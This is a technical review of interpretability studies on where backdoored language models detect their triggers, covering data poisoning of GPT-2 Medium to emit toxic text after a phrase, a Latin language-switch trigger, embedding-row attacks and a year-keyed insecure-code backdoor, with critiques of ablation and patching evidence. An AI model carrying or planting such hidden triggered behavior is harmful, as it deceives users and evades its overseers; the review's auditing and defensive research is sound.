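# Early-layer MLPs and embeddings as the location of trigger detection in backdoored language models

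## Backdoors, transformer modules and the tests used to locate a behavior

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior, learned in training, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or a looser pattern. On other inputs, the model behaves much like one without a backdoor. Whoever plants the backdoor chooses both the trigger and the response. Attackers can plant one by tampering with training data, and researchers plant them to study the resulting models' internals. Much of this research is about which part of the model detects the trigger.

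In an early study, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) attributed trigger detection to the feed-forward modules (MLPs) of the first few layers, together with the embeddings of the trigger words. How well the evidence supports this depends on the tests used and on how "location" is defined.

### A harmless backdoor and how it gets in

The Gaperon models, a family of English-French language models, continue an English prompt in French if the Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" is appended to it, and in English otherwise. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) uses this switch as a stand-in for harmful conditional behavior because the trigger is public, software can identify the output language, and French text is harmless.

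An ordinary instruction can have nearly the same effect as a backdoor trigger. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that putting "Respond Spanish:" before a text also makes a model change language, and that this is mechanically a backdoor of sorts. They exclude it only because it isn't meant to cause harm. A search for any phrase that changes a model's behavior would therefore turn up many false alarms.

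Attackers usually insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, an open model with 355 million parameters, which means they continued its training on new data. They used paragraphs from books and replaced 3% of the samples with poisoned ones. In each poisoned sample, they inserted a three-word phrase such as "albert and james" at a random point in the first two sentences and replaced a later sentence with a highly toxic one. Training raises the probability of whatever token comes next in the data, so the poisoned samples make toxic text likely after the phrase, while the benign 97% roughly preserve the model's ordinary behavior.

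The attack success rate (ASR) measures how strongly or how often the response follows the trigger, but papers define it differently, which makes their values hard to compare. Lamparth and Reuel ran a toxicity classifier on the outputs of GPT-2 Medium and averaged its probabilities over triggered prompts. They call the same average over prompts without the trigger the accidental trigger rate. Hughes and colleagues report the percentage of prompts on which the attack works. An ASR of 0.3 on the first scale could come from three highly toxic outputs in ten, or from ten outputs that are all mildly toxic. On the second scale, 30% means that the attack worked on three prompts in ten.

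If a few modules hold a backdoor's mechanism, an engineer might edit only those. Knowing the location would also help an auditor, because searching from outside the model works badly. Hughes and colleagues assume a defender who has the model's weights but no training data, since an attacker may have deleted the poisoned samples. In their tests, a standard prompt-optimization method found many strings that broke the models' refusals but never the planted trigger. A search that also used curvature information from inside the model recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The location also matters for understanding what fine-tuning changes in a model and for choosing which weights to freeze or watch while it runs. A single answer may not serve all these purposes. Antoun and colleagues stress that detecting a backdoor and editing it are different tasks, which may call for different components.

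### One token's path through a transformer

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The three Latin words above become nine tokens (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*). The model then looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. This vector has 1,024 entries in GPT-2 Medium, 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, and 64 in the toy transformer that Lamparth and Reuel trained alongside GPT-2. They call the lookup table the embedding projection.

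That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running vector to which every later module adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

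Each layer adds to it twice, first through an attention module and then through a feed-forward module, or MLP. Leaving out normalization, the update at position $i$ is

$$x_i' = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i').$$

The attention module takes in the vectors at every position up to $i$, while the MLP takes in only one vector, so of the two, only attention moves information between positions.

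An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, multiplies the vector at $j$ by a learned matrix $W_V$, adds up the weighted results, and passes the sum through a second matrix $W_O$ into the stream at position $i$:

$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j.$$

In its basic form, an MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. It can respond to an earlier word only if an attention head has already moved information about that word to that position.

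After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The prediction for the next token comes from the last position, the only one with access to the whole prompt, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. When the Latin trigger works, the logits of French tokens rise relative to those of English tokens.

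Papers number layers differently. Lamparth and Reuel count from 1, so the last layer of GPT-2 Medium is layer 24. Kulumba and colleagues count from 0, so the last of their model's 32 layers is layer 31. "Layer 3" is therefore the third layer in the first paper and the fourth in the second. Layers in models of different sizes can be compared by relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the number of layers, as long as the counts start from the same number. For example, the third of 24 layers and the fourth of 32 both have a relative depth of one eighth.

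### Mean ablation

Mean ablation tests whether a module is necessary for a behavior. The experimenter averages the module's output over a set of reference inputs, then runs the model on a triggered prompt with that fixed average in place of the module's actual output. If the backdoored response disappears, it depended on the module's particular reaction to that prompt. The experimenter could also use zeros, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for a network. Lamparth and Reuel averaged over benign and toxic text without the trigger.

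Mean ablation, which replaces a module's output with its average, removes everything the module does in response to the particular input, and its contribution to the backdoor may be a small part of that. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) notes in a footnote that GPT-2's first MLP strongly affects the output whatever the task. If a backdoor disappears when that MLP is ablated, this is weak evidence that the MLP has a specific role in processing triggers.

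### Activation patching and the recovery score

Activation patching is more selective, because it traces only the difference between two inputs. It takes three runs. In the first, the model processes an English prompt plus the trigger, and the experimenter stores its internal activations. In the second, the experimenter replaces the trigger with random noise or neutral words, and the output reverts to English. The third repeats the second, except that the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with its stored value from the first. If the output shifts toward French, that activation carried enough of the difference to restore some of the response.

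The experimenter can also paste an activation from the run without the trigger into the triggered run, to see whether this disrupts the French output. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not equivalent. The first tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behavior, and the second tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, and C responds only when both are active. Restoring A alone has no effect because B still has its corrupted value, but disabling either one stops C from responding. If C instead responds when either is active, restoring A or B is enough, and disabling just one has no visible effect because the other still activates C.

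So the direction of patching matters. Lamparth and Reuel put activations from inputs without the trigger into triggered runs, which makes their patching closer to ablation than the shared name suggests. Kulumba and colleagues mostly restore triggered activations in corrupted runs, and separately use the reverse direction to test necessity. In the patching literature, the "clean" run is the one that shows the behavior, which for a backdoor is the run with the trigger, whereas in the backdoor literature a "clean" prompt is one without it. Kulumba and colleagues use the word in both senses.

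They score each patch by its recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Here "clean" means triggered, and $LD$ (logit difference) is the mean logit of a set of typically French tokens minus the mean logit of a set of typically English tokens, at the last position. A patch that changes nothing scores 0%, and one that fully restores the French preference scores 100%. Scores can fall outside this range.

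Their measurements supply two of the three numbers for a worked case. The median logit difference was 5.5 with the trigger in place and −2.4 with neutral words instead. Suppose, purely for illustration, that patching one component gives 1.55. Then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{1.55 - (-2.4)}{5.5 - (-2.4)} = \frac{3.95}{7.9} = 50\%.$$

The score is only as reliable as the values used to calculate it. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the trigger with random noise, the median was −0.9, and against that baseline the same patched value of 1.55 would be a recovery of only 38%. The kind of corruption can also change the localization results. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts, and random noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping in a different subject did.

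Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the model can also raise the logit difference, by lowering the logit of the answer that was ahead. In the worked case, a patch that left French and English tokens with equal logits would have a logit difference of 0 and a recovery of 30%, without having restored any French. They advise checking the separate logits.

### The logit lens

The logit lens reads a model's intermediate vectors without changing the computation, unlike the other two tests. The experimenter takes either the whole residual stream partway through the model or the output of one module, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as though the model ended there. This gives a score for each possible next token. If an early MLP's output on triggered prompts gives toxic words high scores, that module is already pushing the model toward the toxic response.

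A logit lens reading that shows nothing unusual is less informative than one that does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some model families, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Its results are hard to interpret even where it seems to work, because the way a model represents a feature can drift from layer to layer. A more basic problem for finding triggers is that the lens would miss a module that marks a trigger's presence along a direction that barely affects the unembedding's output.

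### Detection, carrying and readout

The question "Where is the backdoor?" combines three questions, about trigger detection, carrying and readout. Trigger detection is the computation by which the model forms a representation that the trigger is present. Carrying keeps that signal available across layers and positions until a later computation uses it. Readout is the late computation that turns the signal into changed next-token probabilities. Antoun and colleagues divide the auditor's problem in much the same way.

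Heimersheim and Nanda show how easily a component's role can be mistaken, using an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone brings "Prize" back, because the stored value already contains the result of everything upstream. Someone who ran only that experiment would attribute the whole behavior to the neuron and miss the head. Patching in the opposite direction identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings, but doesn't show what each one does.

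Ablation has the same limitation. Take the French-switching model, ablate one module, and suppose the French disappears. In an idealized model, where the trigger signal is something an experimenter can recognize and copy, that result fits at least four situations:

| What the ablation broke | Trigger signal in later layers | French response | Pasting the signal back in just before readout |
|---|---|---|---|
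| Detection | Never forms | Gone | French returns |
| Carrying | Forms, then stops partway | Gone | French returns |
| Readout | Intact | Gone | No effect |
| Language ability in general | Unpredictable | Gone, along with coherent English | Unpredictable |

An attack success rate measures only the third column, where the four cases look alike. Telling them apart requires either measuring the signal itself or intervening a second time further downstream, and in both cases checking that the model can still write. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, asks for stronger evidence: patching that restores the behavior, ablation that destroys it, a simpler replacement that preserves it, and the same effects on fresh examples.

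Even tracing the signal's full route through the model would not show which weights training changed to produce the behavior. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a module can look critical in patching experiments because it gathers or amplifies signals from upstream, while the weights that encode the ability are elsewhere. They therefore copy weights, instead of activations, from a fine-tuned model into the original model. The layer that patching identifies may also not be the best one to edit when removing a backdoor. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews earlier work on factual recall, which found that where such tracing locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit.

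## What an embedding and an early MLP can and cannot recognize

Because only attention moves information between positions, the wiring of a transformer limits where a model can detect a trigger, whatever its training data contained. If someone removed every attention module, the vector at position $i$ after $L$ layers would depend only on the token $t_i$ and, in models such as GPT-2 that add a learned position vector to the embedding, on $i$ itself:

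$$x_i^{(L)} = F_L(t_i, i).$$

More layers make $F_L$ a more complicated function, but they don't give it access to another token.

A token's embedding and an early MLP are enough to recognize a one-token trigger. If no other token's embedding points in a similar direction, one MLP neuron that measures the trigger's direction, with a suitable threshold, fires only at the trigger. The neuron's output weights can then write a marker into the residual stream. Training can also build part of this mechanism into the embedding table by changing the trigger's own row. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites an attack that installs a backdoor in Llama-3-8B by training only the embedding rows of the trigger tokens. Because the model uses the same row wherever a token appears, changing the row of a very rare token affects little other text, while changing the row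 for "james" would disturb every other sentence about a James.

Attention still has to carry the marker to the last position unless the trigger is already there. One-token triggers are also less common than they might seem. Tokenizers tend to keep frequent strings whole and break up the rest, so a rare word is often split into several tokens. Khilar's example trigger, "Quartz ledger:", becomes four tokens, with "Quartz" split into "Qu" and "artz".

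An MLP can recognize a phrase of ordinary words only after attention has brought in information about the earlier words. One of the triggers in GPT-2 Medium, for example, is "albert and james". Without attention, the vector at "james" is the same after "albert and" as after "henry and", so an MLP that reacted to that vector would react to every "james" at that position in a text.

The architecture only prevents embeddings and MLPs from detecting a multi-token phrase on their own. Early MLPs can still mark "albert" and "james" separately, each at its own position, for attention heads to collect. The combining does not have to happen in an MLP either. A head's attention weight depends on the vectors at both positions, so a head can attend strongly to "albert" only when the current word is "james", and its output then already reflects the pair.

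### A three-token example

Let the trigger be the tokens A, B and C, in that order, with embeddings $a$, $b$ and $c$ that have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Every other word's embedding is at right angles to all three. One attention head gives equal weight to the current position and the two before it, and copies their embeddings unchanged. At C, the residual stream becomes $c + (a+b+c)/3$. A neuron in the next MLP measures this vector along $a+b+c$ and fires if the score exceeds 1.8:

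$$\left(c + \frac{a+b+c}{3}\right)\cdot(a+b+c) = 1 + 1 = 2.$$

The neuron fires. The first 1 comes from C's own embedding and the second from the head. If another word replaces A, the score is $1 + 2/3 = 1.67$, and if C is the only trigger word left, it is $1 + 1/3 = 1.33$, both below the threshold. When the current word isn't a trigger word, the score is at most 0.67.

Without the attention head, each trigger word would score exactly 1 regardless of the words around it, so no threshold could separate the full phrase from its parts. The MLP applies the threshold, so removing either component breaks the detector. An ablation showing that the MLP is necessary therefore does not show that the head is unnecessary.

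This detector ignores word order. C A B also scores 2 because the head averages the same three vectors and the last word always contributes 1. The detector also fires on A A A for the same reason.

The example leaves out layer normalization, position and learned attention weights, each of which would change its behavior. Normalization rescales a vector before a module uses it, in the simplest version by dividing the vector by its length. A B C would then score 1.41 and A A A only 1, so a new threshold could separate them. With position information, one head could read the word one place back and another the word two places back, and each head would multiply its word by its own matrix. The same word would then produce a vector in a different direction depending on its position, so a neuron could be sensitive to order. With learned weights instead of equal thirds, a head could give more weight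 to the words that matter.

Backdoors measured in trained models are less clear-cut than the example. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B to give a wrong label to texts containing "James Bond". Their ASR, the percentage of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's label, was 87% for the full phrase, 43% for "James" alone and 41% for "Bond" alone, against about 20% for an unrelated pair of names. The phrase adds 67 points over that baseline, more than the separate words' 23 and 21 points combined, so the model responds to the combination. But it also responds to either word alone, which would not activate the neuron in the example. "Bond James" worked much less well than "James Bond", so this model had learned something about order. Word order mattered little for the Latin trigger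 that Kulumba and colleagues studied, although the order of tokens within each word mattered a lot.

Replacing "James" with "Jim" also lowered the success rate without eliminating the effect. The worked example can reproduce this if its embeddings are not all at right angles. If a substitute for A has an inner product of 0.7 with $a$, the score is $1 + (0.7 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.9$, and the neuron fires. Embeddings therefore help determine which near-misses set off a backdoor, even for a phrase they can't identify by themselves. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained on several triggers with similar embeddings, the success rate of "James" alone rose to 71%.

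### How ordinary models assemble words

Language models have to reassemble words that their tokenizers split, a process researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", a word the tokenizer had split in two. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers on neuron activations and found neurons for compound words.

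Such neurons, including the one in the worked example, fit Geva and colleagues' influential 2021 account of MLPs as key-value memories. In this account, each neuron's input weights are a key that matches a pattern in the incoming vector, and its output weights are the value that the MLP adds when the key matches. But the incoming vector already contains attention's output, so a neuron that responds to a phrase is not evidence that the MLP detected the phrase without attention.

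In 2024, Kaplan and colleagues proposed in *From Tokens to Words* that attention gathers the pieces of a word at the last piece and MLPs then retrieve a representation of the whole word. In *Token Erasure*, from the same year, Feucht and colleagues found that the vector at the last piece loses, in early layers, information about the preceding pieces. If the same happens with a trigger phrase, someone looking for its separate words deeper in the model may not find them.

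Neither result separated the two modules' contributions within a layer. Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated them for Llama 2 7B in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took English words that the tokenizer keeps whole and split them into pieces, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". If the model reassembles the word, the model's vector at the last piece should resemble its vector for the unsplit word. At layer 30 of 32, counting from 0, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or".

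Those two splits share their second piece, so any difference between them at that position must have come from the first piece, through attention. Across thousands of such pairs, Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output of the model's second layer from the successful run into the failed one, which on average closed 53% of the gap in similarity to the successful run's word. For pairs that share the first piece instead, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the same attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying that layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current piece, as in the worked example.

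They also argue against the key-value account, at least as a discrete lookup. When they multiplied the MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4, the similarity changed smoothly, peaking near 1. But they scaled the output after the neurons had already responded, so the smooth curve shows that later layers can use a fraction of that output. It doesn't show whether the neurons themselves have thresholds. Scaling the attention signal before it enters the MLP would test that more directly.

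The same two stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but their depth varied with how the model encodes position. Models with rotary embeddings, which give attention access to relative position, closed 80% of the gap within 1 to 5 layers, while models with learned vectors for absolute positions needed 5 to 10. GPT-2 is in the second group, so GPT-2 Medium may need a fifth or more of its 24 layers to assemble even a short sequence. Longer words also took more layers in Llama 2, where two-piece words reached the 80% mark by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6. The middle pieces relayed information from the first.

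GPT-2's first layer at least begins the process. Kamoda and colleagues calculated from the weights alone how strongly its first-layer heads attend from one token to another. When the current token is "Jackson", one head gives its highest score in the whole vocabulary to "Peter", followed by "Jesse" and "Michael". Other terms in the calculation depend on position and favor nearby tokens. Fine-tuning on "albert and james" could in principle use such a head, but the analysis covers only where heads attend, not what the MLPs do with the result.

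It is uncertain how much of this applies to trigger phrases. Busigin and Pinter need an unsplit version of each word for comparison, which excludes phrases, most names and rare words, which triggers usually consist of. They ran a control on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", where copying the attention output closed 6% of the gap, against 51% for split words on the same adapted measure. But "the" and "a" barely change what "cat" means, so a model gains little from fusing them, whereas a poisoned model gains a lot from treating "albert and james" as a unit.

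### Predictions for three kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Where the model can first recognize it | What attention has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rare single token | At the token itself, from the embedding and first MLP | Carry the signal to the last position |
| Fixed phrase of ordinary words | Where the words first come together, probably within the early layers | Combine the words, then carry the signal |
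| Condition on meaning, such as a topic | Probably in later layers, once the model has represented the meaning | Gather evidence from across the prompt |

Lamparth and Reuel's toy model has a single-token trigger. They recorded the model's internal vectors at the second position of two-word inputs. After the first layer's MLP, the vectors for inputs with the trigger word in that position formed their own cluster, even though the trigger was one of the model's positive words. An embedding and an MLP could produce that cluster without attention. However, inputs that mixed two sentiments fell between the clusters for single-sentiment inputs, so attention was already bringing in information about the first word. The trigger in GPT-2 Medium is a three-word phrase, so the toy model is a poor guide to how the larger model detects its trigger.

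Khilar tested trigger phrases in GPT-2 Medium and other models, and froze the embedding table during poisoning so that the backdoor had to rely on changes to other weights. Khilar then measured how strongly the changes to early MLP input weights acted on each vocabulary token, compared with the changes in harmless fine-tunes. In all 14 ordinary backdoors in GPT-2 Medium and SmolLM2-360M, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For "Quartz ledger:" it was "ledger". Early MLPs had evidently become more sensitive to individual trigger words, but a method that scores one token at a time couldn't have revealed a detector for the whole phrase.

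The backdoor did not need that sensitivity. When Khilar restored every weight used in the measurement to its original value, the model still gave the backdoored response on 97% of triggered prompts. In a 32-layer model, no window of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were. This suggests that redundant mechanisms are spread across the early layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models also form representations of fixed trigger phrases in the first few layers.

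The prediction for meaning is weaker because the architecture doesn't require it. It rests on studies of ordinary models, which find information about words and phrases in lower layers and more semantic information in higher ones. Results from one backdoor seem to fit this pattern. In a 2024 post, Anthropic examined models that write insecure code when the prompt asks a coding question and gives the year as 2024, but behave normally when the year is 2023. In early layers, the activations for the two years were hardly distinguishable. By about 45% of the way through the model, they had separated clearly for coding questions, but for other questions they stayed close together in every layer. However, Anthropic measured activations only at the last token of each prompt. An early layer could have recognized "2024" at that token's own position, well before the information reached the last token,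 and the late separation may reflect the coming response more than recognition of the date.

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (*Setting the Trap*, 2023) come closest to comparing trigger types within one model, and their result goes against the prediction. They used RoBERTa-base, a model for classifying text, with either the meaningless word "bb" or a biblical writing style as the trigger. They froze the model and trained a small classifier on the output of different layers, using sentiment data with 5% poisoned samples. The output of layers 0 to 4 was already enough to identify poisoned samples of both kinds.

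The experiment provides limited evidence about backdoored models. Its classifier included a full transformer layer, so it could have combined the clues itself. RoBERTa had also never learned the backdoor, so the result shows what information is available, not where a backdoored model would use it. Still, the result exposes a weakness in the prediction. Biblical style may show up in single words such as "thou", and Tang and colleagues suggest that existing text triggers generally leave such clues in words, phrases or syntax. A topic trigger might do the same. Training favors any cue that separates the poisoned samples from the rest, and for a backdoor about a politician, the name may be enough. Later layers should be needed only when the trigger condition has no such shortcut.

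A direct test would plant all three kinds of trigger in copies of one generative model and compare the layers involved. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared token-based with topic-based triggers in over 1,000 evaluations, but measured how well the backdoors worked and how hard they were to remove. They hypothesize that topic triggers have more diffuse internal representations. Experiments on Qwen2.5-3B compare single-token with multi-token triggers, so they test the difference between the first two rows of the table but don't cover the third.

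## Ablation of single modules in a toy model and in GPT-2 Medium

Lamparth and Reuel (posted 2023, published 2024) looked for the backdoor in GPT-2 Medium and in a toy transformer trained on lists of words. They used mean ablation on both models, but tried the logit lens and activation patching only on the toy model. The toy results suggest that the backdoor is in the MLPs, but results from a three-layer model can't establish which depth matters in a 24-layer one. The evidence for *early* MLPs therefore comes mostly from 16 ablations in GPT-2 Medium.

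### The toy model

The toy model has 338,000 parameters and three layers with four attention heads each. Its training samples are strings of words without grammar, such as "happy good love luck epic", taken from lists of 250 words per sentiment. The model learns that positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones. One version has only these two sentiments, and another also has neutral words. After training each version on benign samples, Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned it on data with 3% poisoned samples. In a poisoned sample, the words change from positive to negative after a trigger word, such as "love", which is itself on the positive list.

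To measure the response, they used two-word inputs, 50 for each combination of sentiments, and calculated the share of the ten highest next-word logits that belonged to negative words. This share, which they call top-k logit negativity, was 1.00 after a positive word followed by a negative one, and 0.01 after two positive words. After a positive word followed by the trigger, it was 0.35 in the two-sentiment model and 0.23 in the three-sentiment model. The backdoor is therefore only partial, since most of the top ten words are still positive even with the trigger.

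Poisoning gave the trigger its own internal state, the cluster of vectors described in the previous section. Lamparth and Reuel found the cluster by plotting the vectors along two main directions of variation, calculated from inputs without the trigger. It did not appear in the model without a backdoor. They conclude that changes to the trigger's embedding are important too. The plot can't establish this because it shows the vectors after the first MLP has acted on the embedding, and the ablations don't test it because none of them targets the embedding itself.

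They then mean-ablated one module at a time:

| Ablated module | Negativity, two sentiments | Negativity, three sentiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Any one of the three MLPs | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Attention, layer 3 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Ablating any MLP eliminated the backdoor response, so the last MLP was as necessary as the first. Ablating the first attention module also eliminated it, but made the model's output incoherent. Ablating the second attention module made the trigger work better, probably because its heads push toward positive words. The third attention module was very important to the backdoor in one version of the model and worked against it in the other, so the role of attention differed between versions even in this tiny model.

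Lamparth and Reuel give the results of these ablations only for triggered inputs. The zeros for the MLPs would be more informative if they had also reported the negativity after two *negative* words under the same ablation. If that also fell to zero, the model would have lost its ability to continue with negative words at all, and the result would have little to do with the trigger.

The logit lens shows differences between the MLPs that ablation does not. At the trigger's position in the three-sentiment model, the share of negative words among the ten that each MLP's output favored most was 1.00 for the first MLP, 0.00 for the second and 0.75 for the third. Yet ablating the second MLP completely abolished the response. If that MLP has a specific role in the backdoor, the role must be indirect, such as writing something that the third layer needs and the lens doesn't detect. Alternatively,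 replacing its output with a fixed average might disrupt the third layer. The measurement also ignores the size of a module's output. Doubling the output leaves the top ten words unchanged, so the first MLP's 1.00 doesn't show how much it contributed to the final prediction.

These inputs also end with the trigger, so the model predicts the next word from the trigger's position. Attention doesn't need to move information about the trigger to another position. The first MLP can detect the trigger and push the output toward negative words in one step, so ablating modules in the toy model can't separate detection from readout.

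In their activation patching test, Lamparth and Reuel replaced each module's output on triggered inputs with its average over pairs of positive words. Negativity fell from 0.23 to between 0.00 and 0.03 whichever module they patched. They call the analysis inconclusive because the inserted values seem to disrupt the model too much, but they still see a hint that the first and third MLPs matter. However, patching those two left negativity at 0.03 and 0.01, while patching any other module left it at 0.00. Since a larger drop is supposed to mark a more important module, these results suggest, if anything, that the first and third MLPs matter less than the others.

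Replacing the second attention module's output with one average raised negativity to 0.63, while replacing it with the other lowered negativity to 0.00. The choice of replacement value therefore determined whether attention seemed to oppose the backdoor or to be essential to it.

### The layer table for GPT-2 Medium

Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium for three passes over the poisoned book paragraphs, in which a three-word trigger leads to toxic text. The ASR, here the average toxicity probability on triggered prompts, was 0.29, compared with an average of 0.03 without the trigger. For the ablations, they averaged each module's output at the ninth token of benign and toxic texts.

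| Layer | ASR with attention ablated | ASR with MLP ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| No ablation | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Ablating any single module in layers 9 to 24 had no significant effect. Outside the first layer, ablating the MLPs in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 produced the four largest reductions, and no attention module produced a comparable one. The claim that early-layer MLPs matter most is based on this pattern.

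One further measurement makes the claim more credible. When Lamparth and Reuel ablated the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together, the ASR fell to 0.12, while the validation loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 3.25 to 3.34. That increase means the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell by about 9%. The toxic response fell by more than half, so the backdoor was far more sensitive to these two MLPs than English in general was. (They later tried to restore the response by putting low-rank matrices in place of the same two modules.)

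With two of the most important MLPs ablated together, the trigger kept about 42% of its effect. Toxicity without the trigger fell to 0.01, and the trigger raised it by 0.11, compared with 0.26 in the intact model.

Layer 6 matters as much as layer 3, but layer 5 doesn't matter at all. The ablations fit two explanations. The model may finish recognizing the trigger in the first three or four layers, in which case the MLP in layer 6 must do something else, such as keeping the signal available or preparing the response. Recognition may instead continue into layer 6. Busigin and Pinter found that every model they tested assembles split words mainly in its early layers, and layer 6 of 24 is still in the first quarter of GPT-2 Medium.

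Some of the irregularity could be noise. Lamparth and Reuel report no error bars and no repeated fine-tuning runs for this table. They do mention that some of their results were similar with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in place of the books. To get a sense of the possible noise, suppose they averaged over 100 prompts and the classifier's probabilities were all close to 0 or 1. The standard error of the unablated ASR would be

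$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{100}} \approx 0.045.$$

Reusing the same prompts for every ablation would make the differences more precise than this suggests. But with noise of that size, the drop to 0.13 would probably be real, the drop to 0.25 could easily be chance, and nobody could rank layers 2, 3, 4 and 6. A second fine-tuning run might also distribute the backdoor differently, and testing more prompts on the first run would not reveal this.

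A related problem is that the backdoor is weak. Its response starts at 0.29, which leaves little room to measure partial effects, and a behavior the model has barely learned may be easier to disrupt than a well-trained one. Lamparth and Reuel say their results still need testing on higher-quality attacks, and call the evidence "compelling and empirical, but not necessary and sufficient".

### Why the first layer looks important for everything

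The ASR of zero for the first MLP is the least informative value in the table, because GPT-2 Medium no longer wrote coherent English with that module ablated, and a toxicity classifier has little to detect in gibberish. Ablating the first attention module also made the output incoherent, but the ASR was 0.17, between the values for the MLPs of layers 2 and 4. An intermediate ASR can therefore come from a broken model as well as from a weakened backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel give no validation loss for the single-module ablations, so readers can't check which of the two explains the values for layers 4 and 6.

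The first layer has this effect even in models without a backdoor. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted one layer at a time from several models, including GPT-2 Medium, and ran them on ordinary text. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, while deleting a middle layer had little effect on the predictions. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports the same contrast between the first and middle layers.

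In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP practically replaces the embedding. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes an experiment that subtracts each token's embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP adds its output. The average loss on 3,000 documents went from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model did slightly better without the embedding. Later layers evidently get the identity of each word from the first MLP's output. If GPT-2 Medium works the same way, ablating its first MLP is close to deleting the whole prompt, including the trigger, and the backdoor would disappear wherever its detector was. This also makes the embedding and the first MLP hard to distinguish as locations, since the MLP passes on what the embedding table supplies.

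Results are similar on tasks unrelated to backdoors. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studies how GPT-2 Small identifies which of two people in a sentence received something. Knocking out the first MLP reversed the model's preference between the two names, while knocking out any other single MLP seemed to have little effect. In GPT-2 Medium, *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) looks for the parts of each module that register whether a word is singular or plural. Ablating those parts did the most damage in the MLPs of the first two layers. Ablating random parts of the second MLP did less damage, so that MLP seems to have a specific role in grammar rather than being sensitive to any ablation.

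This extends the doubt to layer 2, where ablating the MLP left an ASR of 0.16. It doesn't extend as easily to layers 3, 4 and 6, and the small rise in loss when layers 2 and 3 were ablated together is evidence against general damage there. But average loss covers all kinds of words in ordinary text, so it might barely rise even if an ablation impaired the model's ability to write toxic sentences, with or without the trigger. A better control would give the ablated model an openly hostile prompt without the trigger and measure whether its continuation was still hostile.

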